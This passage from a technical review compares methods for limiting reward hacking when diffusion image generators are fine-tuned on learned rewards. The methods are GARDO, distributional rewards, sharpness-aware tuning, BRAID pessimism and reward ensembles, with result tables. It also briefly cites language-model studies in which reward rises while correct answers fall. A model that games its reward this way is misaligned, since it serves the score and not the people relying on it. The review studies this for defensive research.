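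GARDO instead penalises only the images whose reward looks suspicious. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share that the image beats on two other rewards, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. The difference is the image's uncertainty. An image that beats 95% of the batch on spelling but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. An image with the same spelling score that beats 80% and 90% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.10. Because the method compares ranks, the rewards' different scales don't matter.

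At first, the KL penalty applies to the most uncertain 10% of images, which is two or three in each group of 24. This share grows by a tenth when average uncertainty rises above its highest level in the last 20 epochs, and shrinks by a tenth when average uncertainty falls below its lowest level in that period.

As the generator learns to spell correctly, most images in the batch get the same training reward. The gate then selects mainly the images that the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward rank lowest. The generator does not train directly on these two models' scores, but the scores help determine which images to restrain. They are therefore a less independent measure of the finished generator than scores from PickScore, CLIPScore or HPSv3.

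GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL loss passes a threshold, and at least every 100 steps. "Conservative" training here therefore means staying close to a recent version of the generator. If every image were penalised and training reached its ideal solution between replacements, N such stretches would have the same effect as one stretch at β/N. Over 2,000 steps there would be at least 20 stretches, so β = 0.04 would act like 0.002 or less.

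In theory, such a weak penalty is acceptable with a pass-or-fail reward, because repeated reweighting still leaves the passing images in their original proportions. In a real run, however, the new reference also has any flaws the generator has picked up, and the penalty no longer pulls the generator back from them. With a preference reward, the weakening would matter even in theory, because each stretch of training moves the generator further towards the top-scoring images.

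The last component protects diversity. When an image scores above its group's average, the algorithm multiplies its advantage by the distance to its nearest neighbour in DINOv3's features. A good image at a distance of 0.3 from its neighbour gets six times the weight of an equally good one at 0.05. Images below the average keep their full negative weight, so the generator gains nothing by making strange, bad pictures.

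These are GARDO's results on the two rewards.

| Measure | Untuned | OCR, 600 steps | OCR, 1,400 steps | GenEval, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR accuracy | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 5.07 | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 22.41 | 22.31 | 22.34 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| CLIPScore (× 100) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 29.4 |
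| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 9.75 | 9.51 | 9.27 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 21.60 | 21.03 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned both tasks about as well as the unpenalised runs and avoided most of the damage. With GenEval as the reward, PickScore and HPSv3 ended below the untuned model, while the aesthetic score and ImageReward, which control the gate, ended above it. PickScore, HPSv3 and GenEval also fell below their starting points with longer training on OCR.

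On the GenEval task, the ordinary penalty at β = 0.01 scored better than GARDO on aesthetics, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3, but reached only 0.81 on GenEval, against GARDO's 0.95. The choice between the OCR and GenEval rewards also made more difference to HPSv3 and diversity with GARDO. The two versions differed by 0.48 on HPSv3 and 3.35 on diversity, compared with 0.28 and 0.41 with the ordinary penalty. The diversity gap is hard to interpret, because DINOv3 both guides the training and measures diversity.

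A version without the diversity term scored 8.61 on HPSv3 after GenEval training, compared with 9.27 for the full method. The selective penalty and the moving reference made learning fast but did not preserve picture quality by themselves.

The comparison with the ordinary penalty looks different when the two methods reach similar training rewards. He et al. repeated the GenEval task using DiffusionNFT as the underlying algorithm.

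| DiffusionNFT version | GenEval | OCR accuracy | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 400 steps | 0.94 | 0.68 | 21.85 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| β = 0.04, 400 steps | 0.72 | 0.54 | 22.54 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| β = 0.04, 1,200 steps | 0.90 | 0.51 | 21.96 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| GARDO, 400 steps | 0.95 | 0.64 | 22.59 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

After 400 steps, the ordinary penalty seemed to protect the pictures nearly as well as GARDO, but by the time that run's GenEval score reached 0.90, its PickScore had fallen below the untuned model's 22.40. Some of the protection in the earlier comparison with Flow-GRPO may likewise have come from stopping at a lower reward. Staying near the reference model also does not protect every skill that the reward leaves out. The ordinary penalty left the generator worse at spelling than before tuning, while the run without a penalty made it better.

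All the DiffusionNFT versions, including GARDO's, lost at least a third of the original diversity. GARDO's gain in diversity under Flow-GRPO therefore depends on the training algorithm.

He and colleagues also tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, a preference reward. GARDO learned faster than Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty and scored better on metrics not used in training, while GRPO tended to add needless details to the images. This run used a different generator and different prompts, so its scores can't be added to the comparison between OCR and GenEval.

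### Comparing the finished images

Passaro and colleagues object that the usual velocity penalty applies to the sampling path instead of the finished images. This matters in real training, where a generator can lose variety with little increase in the penalty.

Their method, Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), keeps the velocity penalty and adds a term that depends on the whole set of generated images. The full objective is

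(average reward) − λ · R(p) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref),

where R(p) measures how far the output distribution p has departed from what the developer wants to preserve, and λ sets its weight. A policy gradient needs a separate number for each image, so the method asks how much R would fall if the generator made that image slightly more often. It multiplies the answer by λ and adds it to the image's standardised reward. The calculation needs no gradient through R.

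One version of R is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero only when two distributions match. For an image x, the correction is

(average of d(x, x′)) − (average of d(x, y)),

where x′ runs over other images that the tuned generator made from the same prompt, y runs over images from the reference model, and d is the distance between two compressed images, raised to the power 1.75. The first average rewards images that differ from the rest of their group. The second pulls them towards the reference model's output. Suppose two images both have an average d of 9 to the reference images, but one has an average of 5 to its own group and the other 8. Their corrections are −4 and −1, so the update favours the image that is less like its companions. Eight reference images per prompt are enough for this calculation, and it needs no extra network.

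A second version uses the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of image features from three pretrained networks. A third uses DreamSim and only pushes images apart. Passaro and colleagues show that the DreamSim correction is equivalent to the diversity bonus in Liu and colleagues' DRIFT, except for its scale and some details of clipping and standardisation.

Passaro and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and OCR, running each setting three times. The baseline was RAM, a form of reward-weighted regression that uses fresh samples and the velocity penalty. They evaluated every run at the first checkpoint that reached a given training reward. They measured drift as the FID between 64 images from the tuned model and 64 from the untuned model for each prompt, averaged over 256 prompts. These values are much larger than ordinary FID scores because each uses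 so few images.

| Method | Drift, GenEval 0.96 | Diversity, GenEval 0.96 | Drift, OCR 0.96 | Diversity, OCR 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0 | 0.302 | 0 | 0.258 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 119.9 | 0.174 | 219.1 | 0.128 |
| RAM, β = 4 | not reached | not reached | 138.0 | 0.185 |
| RAM, β = 5 | not tested | not tested | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| DFR with MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| DFR with Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
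| DFR with DreamSim | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

The RAM rows are good evidence that the ordinary penalty reduces drift and loss of diversity, rather than only delaying them. On OCR, raising β from 2 to 5 cut drift by 38% and raised diversity by half at the same spelling accuracy, though training took twice as long.

RAM reaches high scores only over a limited range of β, and that range depends on the reward. On GenEval, it reached 0.96 only at β = 2 and 0.95 only at β = 3 or less, while on OCR it still reached 0.96 at β = 5. These limits are somewhat uncertain because a setting counted as successful only if all three runs reached the target within a fixed amount of compute. On OCR, β = 3 failed this test although 2 and 4 passed.

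DFR improved on the best penalised baselines, but its largest improvements in diversity and drift came from different versions. On GenEval, the DreamSim version increased diversity by 29% and reduced drift by about 5%. On OCR, the Fréchet version reduced drift by 12% compared with RAM at the same β, while the DreamSim version's drift was practically the same as RAM's at β = 5.

Passaro and colleagues trained the DreamSim version on one of DreamSim's two networks and measured diversity with the other. This version may still have an unfair advantage on that measure, because both networks learned from human judgements of similarity. The MMD version uses neither network, and on GenEval it still had 13% more diversity and 8% less drift than RAM. Even the most diverse DFR generator had lost a quarter of the untuned model's diversity on the GenEval prompts.

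These gains do not show that the pictures are better. A generator can make 64 different ugly images, and one with no drift keeps every fault and bias of the original. Passaro and colleagues report that, at the same training reward, ImageReward and PickScore were about the same as for RAM. They do not use these scores to rank the methods, because scoring images one at a time cannot detect a generator that makes the same picture every time. They also acknowledge that DFR preserves the original model's biases and that developers have to tune λ together with β.

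Less drift also doesn't mean the choice of reward matters less. Passaro and colleagues tested both sets of generators on the same 256 DrawBench prompts, which makes their side effects directly comparable. The RAM row uses β = 3 for GenEval and β = 5 for OCR.

| Method | Drift, GenEval 0.95 | Drift, OCR 0.96 | Diversity, GenEval 0.95 | Diversity, OCR 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM | 122.1 | 97.2 | 0.214 | 0.252 |
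| DFR with MMD | 120.6 | 95.4 | 0.224 | 0.261 |
| DFR with Fréchet distance | 117.1 | 94.6 | 0.231 | 0.255 |
| DFR with DreamSim | 121.9 | 99.2 | 0.233 | 0.281 |

Under every method, tuning on GenEval moved the images about 23 to 25 points further from the original than tuning on OCR. DFR changed this gap by less than the variation between training runs. DFR narrowed the diversity gap between the GenEval and OCR versions with the Fréchet distance but widened it with DreamSim, where the OCR version's diversity was slightly above the untuned model's 0.274.

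The ordinary penalty reduced drift much more for the OCR reward than for the GenEval reward. With RAM at β = 2, the OCR version had drifted 131 points from the original generator on these prompts, and the GenEval version 123. Raising β to 5 reduced the OCR version's drift to 97. Raising it to 3, the highest value at which the GenEval version still reached the target, reduced that version's drift only to 122. Both generators ended closer to the original, but the difference in drift between the two rewards grew from 9 points to 25.

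## Does repairing the reward work better than restraining the training?

Conservative training limits how far the generator can follow a faulty reward, while repair corrects the reward itself. If two preference rewards disagree only because each has errors, removing the errors makes them agree, and a developer could use either. Both methods lower the bound derived earlier, 2ε/β, on the effect of choosing one reward over the other. A stronger KL penalty raises β, and repair reduces ε, the largest disagreement between the rewards.

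Repairing the reward also lets the generator change a lot to produce better images. But it can't make all rewards interchangeable. A text reader and an aesthetic predictor would score images differently even if both were perfect, because they measure different things.

### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which imperceptible changes to the pixels cause the wrong label. Tuning methods that follow the reward's gradient can similarly find small changes that raise an image's score sharply without making it look better. Training a reward model to resist such changes would take a larger network and more labelled data. Kim and Sim leave the reward model unchanged and change how training uses it.

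Their method, RSA-FT, replaces an image's reward with the lowest reward in its neighbourhood:

r_flat(x) = the lowest r(x + δ) over all changes δ shorter than ρ.

Searching the whole neighbourhood would be slow, so RSA-FT takes a single step of length ρ in the direction in which the reward falls fastest:

r_flat(x) ≈ r(x − ρ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖) ≈ r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖.

The last expression, which holds for small ρ, is the ordinary reward minus a penalty of ρ times the length of its gradient. Suppose ρ is 0.01. An image with a score of 0.30 and a gradient of length 4 has a flattened reward of 0.26, while an image with a score of 0.29 and a gradient of length 1 has a flattened reward of 0.28. The flattened reward therefore ranks the second image higher, even though its ordinary reward is lower.

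RSA-FT treats the generator's weights in the same way, following an older technique called sharpness-aware minimisation. Each training step generates an image as usual and computes the gradient of its reward. It uses this gradient to find a small change to the pixels and a small change to the weights, both of which lower the reward. It then generates the image again with the changed weights, adds the pixel change, and computes the gradient of the resulting reward. It applies this second gradient to the original weights, so the generator learns from improvements that survive small changes to the pixels and weights. The extra generation and gradient roughly double the computation per step.

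To test the idea behind the method, Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and measured sharpness, the average fall in reward within the neighbourhood, throughout the run. They estimated human preference with PickScore and ImageReward rather than ratings from people. Sharpness correlated with PickScore at −0.802 and with ImageReward at −0.669, so both scores tended to be lower when the HPSv2 reward was steeper. However, sharpness and the scores may both have drifted as training went on, and two quantities that drift in opposite directions correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

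Comparing tuning runs with and without flattening is a better test. Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to DRaFT-LV and to three other methods that use the reward's gradient: AlignProp, ReFL and DRTune. AlignProp sends the gradient back through a random number of final steps, chosen anew at each update. ReFL stops sampling early and scores an estimate of the finished image. DRTune also scores an estimate, but sends the gradient through about a tenth of the steps, spread evenly over the process.

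The table shows how much RSA-FT changed each score compared with the same method without it. All the runs trained on HPSv2, so PickScore and ImageReward are independent measures. The HPSv2 scores come from version 2.1 and are multiplied by 100.

| Generator | Tuning method | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | DRaFT-LV | +1.41 | +0.24 | +0.065 |
| SD 1.5 | AlignProp | +7.09 | +1.32 | +0.496 |
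| SD 1.5 | ReFL | +0.86 | +0.17 | +0.138 |
| SD 1.5 | DRTune | +0.64 | +0.01 | +0.061 |
| SDXL | ReFL | +1.45 | +0.42 | +0.072 |
| SDXL | DRTune | +1.38 | +0.16 | +0.113 |
| SD 3 | ReFL | +0.21 | +0.04 | +0.017 |
| SD 3 | DRTune | +0.55 | +0.08 | +0.050 |
| FLUX.1-dev | ReFL | +0.16 | +0.07 | +0.019 |
| FLUX.1-dev | DRTune | +0.26 | +0.08 | +0.035 |

The paper reports conflicting ImageReward scores for ReFL and DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table uses the scores from the paper's ablation, where the DRTune score matches the paper's text.

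Every entry is positive, but the gains are much smaller on the newer generators. On Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL and DRTune lowered PickScore from the untuned model's 22.40 to 22.37 and 22.33, respectively. RSA-FT brought both to 22.41, which reversed these small losses but did not noticeably improve on the untuned model.

RSA-FT also raised HPSv2, the training reward, in every run. The ordinary runs therefore had not reached the highest possible HPSv2 score, and part of the benefit must come from more effective training. This is clearest for AlignProp, which raised HPSv2 only from 23.57 to 24.93 without RSA-FT, while ReFL reached 34.95. AlignProp's huge gain under RSA-FT seems to come more from improving a run that had barely learned than from preventing reward hacking.

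DRaFT-LV gives a cleaner example of a repair. On the DrawBench prompts, it raised HPSv2 from 24.02 to 25.59 but lowered PickScore from 21.02 to 20.96. With RSA-FT, HPSv2 rose to 26.67 and PickScore to 21.12.

Kim and Sim's results are less consistent than their claim that the pixel and weight changes each help and work best together. With DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5, either change alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, and combining them restored it. On Stable Diffusion 3, changing only the weights scored higher on HPSv2 and PickScore than changing both. Kim and Sim also chose ρ using the same judges and test set as in their evaluation, which gives RSA-FT a slight advantage, although scores differed little between settings. A study with 17 raters supported the method, but they consider the study too small for firm conclusions.

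These experiments barely test reward sensitivity, because every run with a single reward used HPSv2. The closest they come to swapping rewards is a comparison of two mixtures, one of HPSv2 and PickScore and one that adds the aesthetic predictor. On ImageReward, which wasn't used to train either mixture, the difference between the two shrank from 0.025 to 0.009 under RSA-FT with DRTune, but grew from 0.001 to 0.019 with ReFL. Such small differences could easily be noise, and Kim and Sim report no repeated runs.

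They did not test a KL penalty either, so we can't tell from their results whether flattening works better than one or helps when combined with one. Flattening does not reliably keep a generator close to its original state. With ReFL, it reduced the FID between images from the tuned and untuned generators from 76.4 to 48.7, but with DRTune, the FID rose from 88.8 to 92.9.

The method can only remove errors narrower than the neighbourhood. If a reward overrates vivid colours in general, every nearby image is just as vivid and just as overrated, so the lowest score among them contains the same error. RSA-FT also currently needs a differentiable reward, which excludes most object counters and text readers. Kim and Sim leave extensions to policy gradients for later work.

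### Lowering the reward where data are thin

A pessimistic reward corrects a different kind of error. It lowers the scores of images unlike those the reward model was trained on, where the model's predictions are least reliable. In 2024, *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* combined such a reward with a KL penalty in a method called BRAID. The run described earlier, in which the requested animals were missing from 389 of 400 pictures, was the paper's baseline, which used the KL penalty without the pessimistic reward.

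Let r be the true reward, r̂ the reward learned from data, and g(x) an estimate of how wrong r̂ could be on image x. BRAID maximises

(average of r̂(x) − g(x)) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref).

The ideal solution is the usual one with r̂ − g in place of the reward: p_ref(x) · exp((r̂(x) − g(x))/β), divided by a constant.

The paper estimates g in two ways. The "bonus" version treats the last layer of the reward network as a list of features and computes

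g(x) = c · √(k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)).

Here k(x, x) is the image's similarity to itself, k(x) lists its similarities to the training images, K holds the training images' similarities to one another, and c and λ are constants. The subtracted term measures how much of the image the training data account for. It is large for an image similar to the training images, so g is small, and close to zero for an image unlike any of them.

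The bootstrap version trains several reward networks on random resamples of the data and uses the lowest prediction as r̂ − g. Suppose three networks score an ordinary photograph 6.1, 6.0 and 5.9, and a strange picture 8.5, 7.0 and 5.2. The strange picture has the higher average (6.9 against 6.0), but the bootstrap version gives it the lower score because it uses the minimum (5.2 against 5.9).

BRAID keeps the KL penalty alongside its uncertainty term because the two guard against different failures. The generator may often make a kind of picture that is rare in the reward's training data, and the penalty doesn't address the reward's errors on those pictures. The uncertainty term doesn't use what the original generator has learned about natural images.

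The paper proves a guarantee for the ideal solution, p̂. Let J(p) be the average true reward under a distribution p, minus β · KL(p ‖ p_ref). Then for any competing distribution π,

J(π) − J(p̂) ≤ 2√C · G.

G is the root mean square of g over the reward's training data. C is the largest ratio between an image's probability under π and its probability in those data. If C is 4 and G is 0.05, BRAID falls short of π by at most 0.2, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

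The proof assumes that g is large enough everywhere that r̂ − g never exceeds the true reward. The true score of p̂ is then at least its pessimistic score. Since p̂ also maximizes the pessimistic score, its shortfall relative to π is at most the gap between π's true and pessimistic scores, which is at most twice the average of g under π. The factor √C converts an average over π into one over the training data.

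The guarantee assumes that |r̂(x) − r(x)| ≤ g(x) for every image the original generator can make, with high probability. The researchers can construct such a g if their class of reward models contains the true reward and each training label is the true reward plus random noise. The second assumption is strong for human preferences. If annotators consistently favour bright pictures over accurate ones, the "true" reward includes this bias, and g does not correct it. The bound also becomes useless when π makes images absent from the data, since C is then infinite. A refined version for kernel-based reward models can stay finite even then, if the data vary enough in the features that matter to π.

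Two pessimistic rewards can disagree as much as two ordinary ones. Suppose two models learn the same true reward from different data, and an unusual image has a true score of 5 and an uncertainty of 3 in both. Their ordinary scores could lie anywhere between 2 and 8. Subtracting the uncertainty gives pessimistic scores between −1 and 5, so the largest possible disagreement is 6 in both cases. But neither pessimistic reward can overrate the image, so an error is less likely to lead a generator to produce it.

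For biological sequences, the researchers used about 700,000 enhancers (stretches of DNA that affect gene activity) and about 300,000 untranslated regions (stretches of RNA that affect how much protein a cell makes). They trained a separate network on part of the data and used its predictions as the true reward. From the rest, they trained r̂ only on sequences scoring below the 95th percentile for enhancers and the 60th for RNA. A method could therefore do well only by producing sequences better than the best examples available to it. Both versions of BRAID scored higher than models tuned on r̂ in the ordinary way, and all the tuned models beat methods that direct a generator to produce sequences from a high-scoring class.

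In the image experiment, the labels for about 255,000 photographs came from the LAION aesthetic predictor. The researchers made r̂ a smaller network than the predictor it imitated, so that errors were likely. BRAID again beat ordinary tuning on the score with the LLaVA check described earlier, even with each method's best checkpoint used instead of the collapsed final one. The "bonus" version beat the baselines at a wide range of strengths.

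The researchers chose checkpoints and the strength of the pessimism with some access to the true reward. For the sequences, they gave each method 2,400 samples scored by the true reward. A developer who tunes on human preferences would have to collect new ratings to make these choices.

Because BRAID and ordinary tuning used the same β, the comparison shows that pessimism helped when added to a penalty. The paper does not test pessimism alone or compare BRAID with a stronger penalty. It also uses one reward per task, so it does not measure how much the results depend on the choice of reward.

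Later theory suggests that pessimism and penalties partly substitute for each other. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), a theoretical paper about tuning language models, derives the pessimistic reward

−β log(average of exp(−r/β)),

where the average covers the values that the true reward might have. If these follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β). With σ = 1, it subtracts 0.25 at β = 2 but 1 at β = 0.5. A developer who weakens the penalty should therefore use a more pessimistic reward. With a very strong penalty, the plain average is enough.

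### Averaging several rewards

A developer can also mix rewards in the hope that their errors cancel. Suppose each reward's score is the true quality plus an error shared by all the rewards and an error of its own. Averaging m rewards leaves the shared error unchanged. If the individual errors are independent and have equal variance, averaging divides that variance by m.

In this example, Reward 1 likes garish colours, Reward 2 slightly dislikes them, and neither detects an extra finger.

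| Image | True quality | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colours | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Garish colours | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Extra finger | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Reward 1 alone scores the garish image above the natural one. Averaging the two rewards corrects this order because the garish image's errors of +3 and −1 partly cancel. But both rewards overrate the image with the extra finger by 4 points, so the average does too, and that image ranks first. It still ranks first if we use the lower of the two scores, which gives 7 for the natural image, 4 for the garish one and 8 for the one with the extra finger.

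Disagreement between the rewards is an equally poor warning here. Their scores differ by 4 points on the garish image and not at all on the extra finger. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement can reveal an error specific to one judge but not one that all judges share. He and colleagues' method has the same limit because it uses disagreement between rewards to decide which images to penalise.

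In experiments on language models, using several reward models or evaluators helped but did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models worked better than single ones. Groups whose members differed from the start of pretraining generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied groups did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with several evaluators instead of one. The reward curve became smoother, but with long training the reward still rose while the share of correct answers fell.

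PickScore and HPSv2 resemble the less varied groups, since both were fine-tuned from the same version of CLIP. Mixing them should therefore remove fewer errors than mixing either with an object detector. But even dissimilar rewards can miss the same errors. When Hong and colleagues combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO, an object detector, the images still had artefacts, so they built ArtifactReward to detect them.

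Mixing rewards can also help without cancelling errors, because one reward can measure what another leaves out. In the human votes that Ban and colleagues collected, the generator tuned on both PickScore and a checklist beat those tuned on a single preference reward. The model that Clark and colleagues tuned on PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor together nearly always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the untuned model did so less than half the time. Clark and colleagues attribute this to PickScore and HPSv2, which compare the image with the prompt. But the tuned model also made some simple drawings too elaborate, so the mixture did not remove every bias.

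Developers can also mix finished models instead of rewards. Clark and colleagues tuned one set of LoRA weights on PickScore and another on HPSv2, then added them in different proportions. This gave smooth transitions between the two styles without further training, but the mixed models' images were still more saturated and detailed than the untuned model's.

A mixture of rewards replaces the choice of one reward with a choice of weights. The weights could matter as much as the original choice, particularly when the rewards have different scales. Measuring this would require tuning one generator on several mixtures, with and without a penalty, and none of these image studies did so.

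### Randomising the reward

It takes less computation to get many rewards from one aesthetic predictor by randomly switching off parts of it, as Clark and colleagues did. This technique, called dropout, slightly changes the reward at every evaluation, so tuning cannot rely on any single quirk. As described earlier, the images still collapsed, even at a dropout rate of 0.95. All versions of the predictor use the same learned weights and CLIP features, so they share many errors that averaging cannot remove.

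Clark and colleagues next rewarded variety directly by adding a term for the difference between images in the same training batch. To save computation, they compared each image with only one other, measuring the difference either pixel by pixel or with LPIPS. Neither version worked well. A large weight on LPIPS made the images more varied but lowered their aesthetic scores and made some overly stylised.

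They did not compare dropout or the variety term with the KL penalty, early stopping or LoRA scaling, which they tested on a different reward.
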